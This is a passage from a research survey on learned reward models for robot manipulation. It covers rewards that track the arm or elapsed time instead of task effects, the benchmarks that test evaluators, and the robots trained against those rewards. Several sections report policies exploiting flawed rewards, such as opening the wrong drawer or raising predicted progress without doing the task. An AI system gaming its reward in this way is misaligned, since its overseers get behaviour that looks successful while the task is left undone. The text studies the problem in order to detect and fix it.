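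The map showed other errors too. Along one axis, the learned reward rose with the fingertip's offset from the target when it should have fallen. It also rose with torque at one of the joints, although the true reward penalizes torque.

To test whether the surplus inputs caused the failure, which saliency alone could not show, Tien and colleagues removed them. The true Reacher reward depends only on the fingertip's offset from the target and on the torques, so the joint angles, the angular velocities and the target's absolute coordinates are unnecessary. The policy did far better without these inputs, and its performance fell almost in proportion to how many were left in. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs also rose slightly when they were removed, so the recordings must have held some evidence against these inputs that the network had not fully used. This repair worked because the experimenters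 could see from the reward formula which inputs were unnecessary. Nobody has a comparable list for the pixels of a video, where the nearest equivalent is to mask the arm.

### The robot's joints and the patient's mouth

Feeding failed for a different reason. Nearly all the recorded attempts approach the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon forwards also brings it closer. The reward model learned to reward the signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have penalised the distance. The robot therefore carries the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Removing the joint angles and other irrelevant inputs did not help, because the true reward itself uses the offset between spoon and mouth. Feeding is thus a poor example of an agent-tracking reward, since the reward model used the right measurement but extrapolated it wrongly.

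Itch Scratching combines both faults. Its reward model has the same error with signed distance, and it also puts large positive weights on the commands to two of the arm's joints. The resulting policy keeps the tool near the itch while turning the last section of the arm in a circle. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to fix this. A scratch counts only if the tool touches a new place near the target without pressing too hard, so detecting one requires several inputs from two successive moments. When Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had happened, performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network learns simple cues that hold throughout an attempt, such as a steady joint command, before it learns a combination of inputs that matters only at certain moments.

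A variant of Feeding, in which the reward model received no information about the food, is closer to the closed-drawer case. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the reward model's input included the food. Without that information, the reward model put more weight on the spoon's position, and also on a joint angle and two arm commands that are irrelevant to the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts, even though its own input didn't include the food. A policy can therefore learn to keep the spoon level without information about the food, provided its reward depends on whether the food reaches the mouth.

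Tien and colleagues also tried two general remedies. The first penalized the policy for leaving the kinds of states in the recordings, as estimated by a separate classifier. The policy learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performance got worse. The second added fresh comparisons. In each of 50 rounds, they labelled ten new attempts by the current policy with the true reward, added them to the dataset, and continued training. Performance stayed poor, even though the labels were correct and the new pairs showed the policy's own mistakes. They call this a preliminary exploration, and they trained the reward model for only ten passes over the data in each round. Still, the result suggests that collecting the right pairs does not guarantee that a network will learn from them.

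### Calm water as a sign of success

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) deliberately added a misleading cue in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, whereas the cues in the three robot tasks were already there. Their agent is a marker that carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal cell, in a much simpler environment than a robot arm's. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms down when it stops. If the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, but the water would calm down just as well if the agent stopped in a corner.

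At most a tenth of the recordings had low returns, to imitate real archives where failures are rare. Ordinary preference learning then gave widely varying results, because runs tended to either go well or fail outright, depending on whether the reward model had learned the planted cue. On an empty grid, the average true return over five runs was 12.9, with a standard deviation of 8.2. With a row of lava to cross, it was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. In a larger set of 25 runs, 6 failed.

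Chen and colleagues reduced the failures to 2 in 25 by choosing comparisons more carefully. Their method picks the attempt whose rank would remove the most uncertainty about the reward network's weights, then collects comparisons until it can place that attempt in a sorted list. The attempt's position implies a preference between it and every other attempt on the list. The difference between 6 and 2 failures could be chance (p = 0.08). In the lava task, ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent, five times as many as the new method used.

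The same training data can therefore give a good reward in one run and a bad one in the next. But 6 in 25 is not an estimate of how often learned rewards fail in practice, because the experimenters deliberately created the conditions for failure. Tien and colleagues likewise selected tasks that show the failure. They report an exception in their appendix, a simulated runner called HalfCheetah whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 7,140 pairs or more, the learned reward no longer favoured the worse policy by any real margin. The goal in that task is a feature of the agent's own movement, so a reward model should track it. The networks in all these experiments were also small and trained from scratch, mostly on short lists of measurements. Simulation can show that a mechanism exists and what triggers it, but not how common the fault is among large pretrained models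 that grade real video.

### When the reward is a classifier

In adversarial imitation, where a classifier D (the *discriminator*) supplies the reward, that reward can also be written in terms of the odds that an image is the expert's:

$$-\log(1-D) = \log\left(1 + \frac{D}{1-D}\right)$$

If an image is equally likely to be the agent's or the expert's, the odds that it is the expert's are 1. If better lifting doubles those odds, the reward rises from 0.69 to 1.10. Now suppose the expert's gripper has a different colour, which by itself makes the odds 1 to 100. The same improvement in lifting doubles these odds too, but the reward only rises from 0.01 to 0.02. The colour difference shrinks the part of the reward that the agent can influence. It doesn't cause odd behaviour, as the velocity input did when it made the Reacher arm spin, because the agent can't repaint its gripper.

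The problem grows as the agent improves, because its lifting no longer distinguishes it from the demonstrators. Żołna and colleagues used 100 human demonstrations in their gripper-colour experiment. They randomly distorted the colours and brightness of the images and ended episodes early so that the agent's data would contain few successes, but the standard method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), still performed worse with the changed gripper colour.

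Żołna and colleagues then left the robot unchanged and put two extra blocks on the table. GAIL's best reward in the first 12 hours of training fell from about 165 to about 30, out of a possible 200. The discriminator could recognise the expert's images by the blocks' 100 starting layouts. They confirmed this with two tests. GAIL did much better when the agent's attempts started from the same layouts, and the discriminator classified 25 new human demonstrations as the agent's. The spurious feature here is part of the scene, so only the colour experiment is evidence about agent features.

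Their solution, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), uses the first ten frames of each recording, in which little or no task behaviour has happened yet. Anything that separates the expert's early frames from the agent's must be irrelevant to the task. If G is the usual training objective of the discriminator, TRAIL maximises

$$G(\text{expert}, \text{agent}) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on early frames} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\; G(\text{early expert}, \text{early agent})$$

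The second term switches on whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly, and it trains the discriminator to unlearn whatever made that possible. TRAIL lifted better than the human demonstrators, both with the changed gripper and with the extra blocks. It also worked with any number of early frames from one to twenty. However, early frames show only what is visible before the work starts, so they would reveal a gripper's colour but probably not a characteristic way of reaching.

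An agent can partly succeed at a task even when its learned reward is almost useless. Żołna and colleagues built a reward that was 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every agent frame. It contained no information about how well the agent was lifting, yet agents trained on it reached about half of TRAIL's score on the simple lifting task. They presumably learned something from the human demonstrations in their training data. Agents trained with this reward learned nothing when the extra blocks were present.

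Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, replaced the discriminator with two models that predict the next observation, one trained on the expert's recordings and one on the agent's. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities that they give to what happened next:

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{expert}}(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) - \log p_{\text{agent}}(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$$

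A feature that never changes during an attempt is easy for both models to predict, so it should add little to the difference. To test this, 8 or 16 random binary digits were added to the measurements of simulated robots and kept constant throughout each attempt. The expert's recordings contained only a limited set of patterns, while the agent could get any pattern. With 8 digits and ten expert patterns, the predictive reward still worked, but the performance of a carefully regularised discriminator dropped significantly. A constant pattern resembles a gripper's colour, so this test provides little evidence about movements, which change from one moment to the next.

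A more recent experiment used a robotic version of Klask, a table-top game in which players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal, and its learned reward may have responded to the agent's movement instead of the ball. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tested a trained discriminator on recorded situations in which only the distance between peg and ball was changed. The discriminator's estimate fell steadily as the distance grew, but only from 0.52 to 0.50. The paper does not claim that this narrow range caused the agent's poor play. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, whereas the agent gave commands of exactly 1.0 on 99.65% of steps, and the paper notes that the discriminator may have separated the two by the size of their commands alone. Its overall accuracy was only 55–60%, so it cannot have made full use of this difference, although the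 training procedure also froze it whenever it became too good at identifying the agent.

A reward based only on the robot's body can still help it learn a task. In a simulated task of putting objects on a plate, *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gave the discriminator eight joint positions and no information about the objects. The discriminator compared a student policy's positions with those of a teacher that succeeded in 94% of attempts. The student's success rate rose from 26.2% to 76.6%, or from 20.3% to 58.6% if the object still had to be on the plate at the end. The student already used camera images to guide its movements, so bringing its poses closer to the teacher's may have refined an existing skill. If the eight positions include the gripper's fingers, they would also partly indicate whether the gripper was holding anything.

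So an agent-tracking reward may still work if good movement and success are correlated closely enough in the situations where the policy trains. However, this result comes from a single training run, and the success rate does not show how the remaining attempts failed. Zhu and Wang also found that a discriminator with 99.8% accuracy produced no improvement. In a control with random rewards, the success rate briefly reached 42% during training.

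### Same movement, different object

Preference pairs can also hold the action constant and vary the object. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared attempts in which a simulated arm handled the larger of two cubes with attempts in which it handled the smaller one the same way. The larger cube always had the same colour in each task's training data, and the researchers then swapped the two cubes' colours.

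| Task | Measurements as input: same colours, swapped | Images as input: same colours, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98%, 54% | 83%, 17% |
| Push | 100%, 99% | 100%, 61% |
| Place | 100%, 83% | 98%, 46% |
| Pull | 100%, 87% | 100%, 5% |

The percentages are the reward model's accuracies on new pairs. Colour and size coincided perfectly in every training set, so the training pairs did not determine which cue the model would use. Accuracy after the swap ranged from 5% to 99%, and the task and the form of the input made a large difference. At 5%, the reward model nearly always gives the higher score to the attempt with the wrong cube. A policy that follows this reward model would produce wrong-object failures, but those failures would not show whether the reward follows the arm.

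Hwang and colleagues reduced the error by attaching a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and training the reward model to account for the preference using features that match the reason. When they trained on two tasks together, accuracy for picking up the cube after the swap rose to 82% with measurements and 71% with images. A program generated the reasons, so they were always relevant, but people may give irrelevant ones.

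People can also correct a robot by dragging its arm, but this changes many things at once. If someone pulls the arm away from a laptop that stands next to a cup, the correction doesn't show which of the two the arm should avoid. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, keep the robot's movement fixed and let the person move the objects. In their simulated test with a laptop and a cup, no model trained on arm corrections learned that only the laptop mattered. When the experimenters moved the laptop and replayed the same arm movement, one model learned a penalty close to the true one, using hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the gripper. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and a fourth, whose inputs contained too little information about the scene, did not connect the penalty with the laptop.

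### A policy that carries nothing to the box

A robot can ignore the object even if no reward model was involved in its training. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies π₀, a policy that learned from demonstrations. The policy receives camera images, an instruction and *proprioception*, the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper. *ReViP* defines *false completion* as a policy behaving as if it has finished although the images show that the goal is unmet. In a typical case, the robot drops an object but still moves to the place where it should put it down.

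To test what the policy relies on, Li and colleagues closed a real robot's gripper too early, next to a cup. The gripper reading was then consistent with a grasp, while the camera images showed the cup still standing. In 46 of 50 trials the robot went on to the goal with an empty gripper. When they set the proprioceptive input to zero, it did so in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. The policy therefore relied heavily on the robot's own state. A good reward model would score these empty deliveries low, but one that tracked the arm might score them almost as high as real ones and so reinforce the behavior.

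Zeroing the input also reduced success in normal trials from 70% to 40%. The policy may need proprioception, or it may only have come to depend on it. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) supports the second explanation. Its policies never received the robot's state, but they had wide-angle wrist cameras and chose movements relative to the hand's current position. On real robots, their success rate at unfamiliar heights was 85%, against 0% for policies that did receive the state. However, *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) cites studies in which proprioception clearly helped as well as studies in which it did harm.

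Li and colleagues kept the input and strengthened the policy's visual processing. A separate vision-language model describes the current stage of the task (e.g. that the robot is not holding the cream cheese), and its internal representation of that description adjusts how the policy processes the images. On five simulated tasks in which the object drops partway through, the average success rate rose from 38% to 62%.

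## Tests of reward models on real robot video

In a simulator, a program can check whether a drawer is open, but with a real robot someone has to watch the video and decide. Liang and colleagues did this for RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark released in November 2026 with their survey of reward models. It contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot attempting 52 tasks. The robots were running learned policies on RoboChallenge, a platform that tests such policies on standard tasks, so nobody had to stage the failures.

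### Motion without its effect

Annotators went through each execution frame by frame and marked when the robot met or undid a requirement of the task. A program turned these marks into a score for the task state over time, and this score can fall. In one video, it drops to zero when the robot knocks over the shelf on which it has just put a book.

The Action–Effect suite pairs failures, in which the robot makes the motion without achieving the effect, with executions that achieve it. Each pair consists of two separate recordings, so the movements are similar but not identical, and the recordings can differ in length.

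Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They define *false credit* as the share of failed attempts whose final score reaches the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. The table gives each evaluator's false credit on 34 failed attempts. Its last column gives the correlation between the evaluator's score and elapsed time on successful videos, where 1 is perfect.

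| Evaluator | False credit | Correlation with elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 0.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9% | 0.88 |
| Robometer | 9% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.93 |
| Jev 1.14 | 12% | 0.91 |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 0.70 |
| TOPReward | 56% | 0.38 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 56% | 0.32 |
| LRM-8B | 56% | 0.20 |
| VLAC-8B | 72% | 0.41 |

The threshold is the median score of the completed attempts, so an evaluator whose scores were unrelated to the outcome would give false credit to about half of the failures. Four of the evaluators in the table are near that level. Their scores seem to carry little information about these failures, which is a different fault from tracking the arm. Only VLAC-8B is well above half, by about seven or eight attempts.

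A low false-credit figure doesn't rule out an agent-tracking reward either. The hypothetical reward model in the drawer test gave 1.0 to a success and 0.9 to an empty pull. It would have no false credit, because 0.9 is below the median.

The 34 failures also come from two suites. Some are motion-only, while in others the robot handles the wrong object, uses the wrong destination or does steps out of the required order. The published percentages combine both suites, so a high percentage could reflect either kind of mistake.

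One video from the Action–Effect suite shows what false credit can look like during an attempt. A robot makes a watering motion with a can, but the plant has not been watered when the motion ends after 11.6 seconds. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this video. Six, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept or raised their score after the failed watering, and three lowered it. However, the can moves with the arm, so the evaluators could have been following the can rather than the arm.

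### Credit for finished actions

The benchmark has a second reference score, which adds credit for every action the robot finishes and never takes that credit away. On 922 one-second steps, this action score rose but the task-state score did not. These steps come closest to testing whether an evaluator rewards the robot's actions instead of their effect on the task.

In one version of the test, the general-purpose models were given two images taken a second apart, labelled BEFORE and AFTER, and had to classify the second as closer to the goal or further from it. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall. All three answered "closer" 9 to 10 percentage points more often on the 922 steps than on steps where neither reference score changed.

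Elapsed time can't explain this gap, because every step lasts one second and the models received no timestamps. But the gap doesn't show that the models were responding to the arm alone. A robot that finishes an action has usually moved something, perhaps into the wrong basket, and the models may have responded to that.

Other results from the benchmark make this a serious possibility. After a drop or a failed release, every general-purpose model predicted a fall in progress at least 10 percentage points more often than it did overall. After a placement at the wrong destination, none exceeded its overall rate by more than 4 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check the instruction. That would be a failure to identify the right object or place, which could happen even if the models weren't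 tracking the arm.

Three specialised models, Flora-Rewarder, VLAC-Cut and SOLE-R1, showed no such gap. They predicted progress on all kinds of steps, including many on which the task state fell: 52% of those steps for Flora-Rewarder, 72% for VLAC-Cut and 51% for SOLE-R1. Robometer predicted progress on 74% of them. Scores that tend to rise whatever happens seem to reflect elapsed time more than anything the robot does.

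The step-by-step results contain very little direct evidence about motion-only failures. The task state falls on 1,702 steps in the benchmark, and only 15 of these follow an action that the robot completed without producing the intended effect.

### Elapsed time as a rival explanation

Liang and colleagues write that a score that ranks the two executions in their Action–Effect suite alike "follows motion or elapsed time". The suite doesn't show which of the two the score follows. In a successful demonstration, the arm moves towards the goal as time passes, so a reward model could learn either cue.

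There is a good reason to suspect the clock in particular. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe time order as the most common source of automatic progress labels. ReWiND, one of the reward models that Tian and colleagues tested, learns by minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\left(r_t-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2+\left(r_t^-\right)^2\right]$$

where r_t is its output for frame t of a successful video with T frames, and r_t⁻ is its output for an artificially spoiled version of the video. The first term is zero if the output is exactly 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end, which is what a clock would give. Only the second term, which pushes the output towards zero on spoiled videos, gives the model a reason to look at what is happening.

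The usual test, value-order correlation (the last column of the table), has the same weakness. It checks whether scores rise with time on successful videos. Liang and colleagues included a control that computes its score from time alone, without using the video. It scored a perfect 1.000, higher than any real evaluator. But it could not rank finished attempts, because it gave them all the same final score, and it never detected a loss of progress.

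One test used 131 executions in which the task state fell at some point or never reached completion, to separate the effect of elapsed time from that of task state. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with task state on most of these executions. This was true of 75% of the executions for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But the differences between the two correlations were small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every evaluator, presumably because time and task state still rise together for much of a failed attempt.

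Elapsed time is a much weaker explanation for the false credit in the table. A reward that tracked only elapsed time would give false credit to 100% of failures, since all its final scores would be equal. Flora-Rewarder gives it to 3%, although its scores follow time closely on successful videos. The six evaluators with the least false credit all have correlations with time above 0.8, and four of the five with the most are below 0.45. If tracking time were the main cause of false credit, evaluators with higher correlations should give more of it.

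Filming one execution with two cameras gives more direct evidence. A robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it again. The front camera shows every step, while the wrist camera misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 for the front view and 0.04 for the wrist view. Both videos are the same length, so the score can't depend on elapsed time alone. The comparison is less informative about whether the score tracks the arm, because the same movement looks different from each camera.

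The prompt format also affects the results. In 22 of Liang and colleagues' videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. Given pairs of images from these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models still rated 55–99% of the steps as progress. When the same models had to score every image in the whole sequence, their scores hardly changed from image to image. The labels BEFORE and AFTER identify the later image in a pair, so the models may rate it as better for that reason alone. Swapping the labels would test this.

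If a score keeps rising during a failed attempt, it may therefore be tracking elapsed time. If a failed attempt ends with a score as high as a success, other causes are more likely, such as a model that is generally uninformative or a score that doesn't depend on the object.

### The same video with a different instruction

RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, includes a benchmark of 2,831 episodes on 14 types of robot. Each model grades every episode from 1 to 5. Its error is the average distance between its grades and the reference grades, all of which a person checked against the video. Of the 22 models tested, Lee and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model did best, with an error of 0.67 grades. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh at 0.91.

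A model whose average error is less than one grade can still make very large mistakes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to the closed drawer and 2 out of 5 to an open one. It also gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but seemed to be holding it above the towel in the last frame. According to Lee and colleagues, the model infers a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence.

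If an arm reaching for a handle leads the reward model to describe the drawer as opened, the score is tracking the agent rather than the drawer. The three clips are consistent with this, but Lee and colleagues chose them to illustrate errors, and the closed-drawer clip was also longer than the open-drawer one. In the monkey clip, the toy had moved to the right place but had not been released.

The most useful control in RoboReward is to keep a video the same and change its instruction. A vision-language model describes a successful video in detail. Language models then propose other instructions for which the same video would be a partial success or a failure, and a final check rejects labels that don't fit. For example, RoboReward might pair a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with the instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, which gets partial credit because the robot handled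 the pepper, or with the instruction to clean the pot, which gets none.

Relabelling a video changes the instruction but leaves the arm's movement, the objects and the video's length the same. A reward model that based its grade only on the arm's movement or the elapsed time would grade both versions the same, and at least one grade would be wrong. Relabelling can therefore expose a model that ignores the instruction.

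A test that pairs the same video with different instructions can't expose a reward model that only checks whether the arm's movement suits the instruction. Such a model would correctly score a pulling motion high for "open the drawer" and low for "clean the pot" without using any information about the drawer. It would also give full marks to a pull that left the drawer closed. A test that detects this error must keep the instruction the same and change the effect on the object.

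RoboReward's other artificial failures, the shortened videos, may even teach a model to base its scores on elapsed time, because they associate an earlier ending with a worse attempt. Lee and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model shows signs of this in Liang and colleagues' tests. Its scores correlated at 0.81 with time on successful videos, but it detected only 4% of the falls in task state. Its five grades are also too coarse to reflect most changes, which would explain some of the missed falls. Its final scores were much better. Of the tenth of executions it scored highest, 93% were complete successes, compared with 47% of a random selection.

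When Lee and colleagues retrained the smaller model without their artificial failures, its average error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45. On the 1,000 episodes from RoboArena, where the failures are real, the error hardly changed (0.81 with, 0.80 without). They conclude that RoboArena alone is too narrow, because it uses a single robot platform, and that artificial failures supply the missing variety. But the rest of the benchmark contains artificial failures made by the same method as those in the training data, so the large improvement from adding them does not show that the model got better at recognising real failures on other robots.

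### Human rankings and the missing failures

Tian and colleagues used only real attempts from RoboArena, where a person scores several policies on the same instruction from similar starting positions. They measured how often a reward model ranked two attempts in the same order as the person did, where guessing would give 0.5.

The tests covered three methods: ReWiND, a version of Robo-Dopamine, and GVL, which asks a general-purpose model (here GPT-5) to score the frames of a video. Their accuracy was 0.72–0.77 on picking up and placing objects. It fell to the low or mid 0.60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and to 0.52–0.62 on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard.

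The fall in accuracy alone doesn't show what the models were responding to. In one pouring attempt, the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising while nuts spilled outside the plate. The models could have been responding to the arm completing its movement, to the passage of time, or to some nuts that may have been landing on the plate. Tian and colleagues also summed the reward over all frames, so the longer of two videos can collect more reward without being better at any moment.

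Their own explanation is that reward models are trained on too few real failures. They tested this on GVL, which can take examples in its prompt without retraining. Written descriptions of typical failures made little or no difference. Adding videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. On pouring and tool use, accuracy rose by about 10%, but only when the examples also showed what reward each moment of the failed attempt should receive.

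Nobody had written such moment-by-moment rewards for the RoboArena videos, so Tian and colleagues used GVL to generate them. They ran it ten times on a pair of attempts and kept a set of rewards that ranked the two attempts as the person had. The rewards for the worse attempt then became the example. In one test, a robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL's reward fell sharply at that moment only when it had been given an example of this kind.

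These results suggest that failure data help, but they don't show that a lack of such data caused the original errors. The descriptions and videos covered typical failures on the same tasks used to test GVL. None of the three conditions added videos of successful attempts instead, so some of the improvement may have come from having any example of the task.

The benchmark results also suggest that the kind of failure data matters. VLAC-Cut was trained on data that included failures, setbacks and recoveries, and it was the best specialised model at detecting falls in task state from a single camera. Yet it gave false credit to half of the failures in the table. Learning to detect falls in task state evidently doesn't teach a model to check whether a switch has flipped or an object is in the right basket.

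Tian and colleagues also consider whether reward models may not get enough information from video, but reply that people judge the same behaviour correctly without access to forces or touch. This is a fair answer to the claim that missing sensors explain every error. However, Liang and colleagues found that a camera view showing less of the decisive evidence lowered performance for 24 of 26 evaluators, and that extra cameras improved all four versions of Robo-Dopamine. Some errors that look like the result of tracking the arm may therefore come from poor visibility.

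### Two judges and what they hold fixed

Two other papers from 2026 come close to a controlled test. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues trained a judge to choose the better of two frames. In some training pairs, both frames came from one successful attempt, and the later frame was labelled as better. In others, the frames came from the same time step of a successful attempt and a failed one with the same starting conditions.

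In the second kind of pair, timing does not help the judge choose. Training only on successful attempts led to a 26% drop in accuracy on these pairs, which could mean that the judge had learned to choose whatever comes later, or just that it had no failures in its training data. When Sudhakar and colleagues trained the judge on both kinds of pair, it reached 90% accuracy on video of eight real-robot tasks, compared with 63% for the best of the other methods.

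Their test holds time fixed but not motion. The gripper may be a millimetre out of line in the failed attempt, and the judge can base its choice on that. This is sensible when the gripper's position predicts whether the grasp will work, but a judge that used only the gripper's position could pass as easily as one that checked the object.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes an open model that estimates the probability that an attempt succeeded, using ten frames of the attempt and the final frames from any extra cameras. On a common type of small robot arm, it classified attempts with 95% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on successes and failures). Its training data, much like RoboReward's, included shortened videos and mismatched instructions as artificial failures. None of its tests holds the robot's motion fixed.

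The closest test gives the model only the final frames. For robots and laboratories that were not in the robot training data, Chen reports how often the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The rate was 0.89 with the full input and 0.78 with final frames alone, so the earlier frames clearly add something. They may show an object that is hidden at the end or a step that the instruction requires, or they may let the model judge by the arm's movement. The test can't rule out reliance on the agent, because the arm also appears in the final frame.

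### How to separate the arm from the clock

None of these tests replays the same arm movement with and without its effect. A laboratory could do so with a drawer, a fixed camera and a robot that can repeat a recorded movement exactly. The experimenters would film the robot opening the drawer, then move the drawer a few centimetres to the side and replay the movement, so that the gripper closes on air and the drawer stays shut. For comparison, they would film the arm standing still for the same number of seconds. They should vary the drawer's position in all the clips so that a reward model cannot use it to tell them apart.

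The table shows what a reward that followed only one of the three cues would do with the final scores.

| Comparison | Follows the arm | Follows the clock | Follows the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty pull and idle arm, both 7 seconds | Empty pull higher | Equal | Equal |
| Idle arm for 14 seconds and for 7 seconds | Equal | Longer clip higher | Equal |
| Success and empty pull, both 7 seconds | Equal | Equal | Success higher |

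A real reward would probably depend on a mix of cues, and the differences between scores would show how much each cue contributes. Suppose the success scores 1.0, the empty pull 0.7, and the idle arm 0.2 at either video length. Then the arm's motion adds 0.5, the drawer's motion adds 0.3, and elapsed time adds nothing.

Two more clips would make the result easier to interpret. The first would show the arm waving about away from the drawer for the same length of time. If this clip scores as well as the empty pull, the reward responds to any movement, not specifically to movement that resembles success. In the second, someone out of view would pull the drawer open with a thread while the arm stays still. This would fill the last cell of the drawer table, although a model might reasonably score the clip lower if the instruction implies that the robot should open the drawer.

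Some reward models need a different test of whether their scores depend on elapsed time. Robometer, as Liang and colleagues ran it, receives eight evenly spaced frames however long the video is, so 7-second and 14-second clips of an idle arm give it effectively the same input. Its score could still depend on a frame's place in the sequence. To test this, the experimenters could repeat one still image eight times and check whether the score rises from the first copy to the last.

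Replaying movements on real hardware is slow, and contact with the handle will always change the arm's path slightly. A simulator can avoid both problems by redrawing the video. Luo and colleagues already redraw simulated executions with the objects that the instruction does not name back in their starting positions and everything else unchanged. Doing the same with the object that the instruction does name would produce an empty pull whose arm movement and timing match those of the successful pull in every frame. The gripper would appear to pull on nothing while the drawer stayed shut, which is close to a real slip. With an object that the robot carries, the result would look less natural, and a low score might only reflect the odd picture.

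## Robots trained against a fixed visual reward

A test on recorded video shows which attempts a reward model scores too highly, but not whether a robot would learn to make more of them. Finding that out requires training a policy on the scores and watching what it does. In the experiments below, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

Lee and colleagues found that reward models that score recorded attempts more accurately tend to train better policies. In simulation, they trained policies on reward models of varying accuracy for three tasks, and accuracy correlated with success rate at 0.83. They then trained a real robot arm and tested it 20 times per task. Success at pulling out a drawer rose from 10% to 90% with rewards given by a person, 80% with the larger RoboReward model and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. On moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the same three rewards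 raised success from 5% to 75%, 50% and 10%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 helped the robot open drawers even though it had given full marks to a closed drawer, but the success rate doesn't show what the robot did in the other 55% of trials.

### What a robot learns from false positives

In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) also looked at the failures. They trained a real robot arm with rewards from their own model, Robometer, and from the smaller RoboReward model. The learning algorithm left the pretrained policy, π₀, unchanged and only chose the noise that π₀ turns into movements. The reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success and ended.

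One task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a table. After about 40 minutes of robot time, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. During training, RoboReward reported 51 successes, 45 of them false, while Robometer reported 18, all of them real. Each model scored the attempts in its own training run, so the two were not tested on the same mistakes. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot had moved something other than the bowl.

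The second task was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often graded this 5 out of 5, so the robot went on to the lid step. After training, the robot often dropped the corn into various parts of the dish rack. The robot moved the corn as instructed, so these are not wrong-object failures. RoboReward could have been giving credit for the arm's movement, the corn's movement or the corn's closeness to the pot.

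*SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward, reports a similar problem with general-purpose models. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, training mostly failed because the robot found ways to raise its predicted progress without doing the task. The models repeatedly gave moderate scores when things were close together or lined up but the task was unfinished.

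### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer gave no false positives with the bowl, but it did much worse with a chest of drawers. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. They counted a wrong-object failure when the arm failed at this and instead opened the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator recorded these outcomes, and the reward models had no access to its records.

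The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it for 5,040 attempts per run, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward. As a control, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

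| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The changes are in percentage points, averaged over five runs for each of the first two rewards and three for each of the others. Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. Since the policy, task and training method were the same as in the control, the increase in wrong-object failures must come from the reward. The last row uses the method from the bowl experiment, which adds predicted progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures reached this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes.

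In a second study with a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared each test attempt before and after training. Across five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had failed for reasons other than a wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. So the robot mostly learned to open drawers, sometimes the wrong ones, rather than switching from the right drawer to a wrong one.

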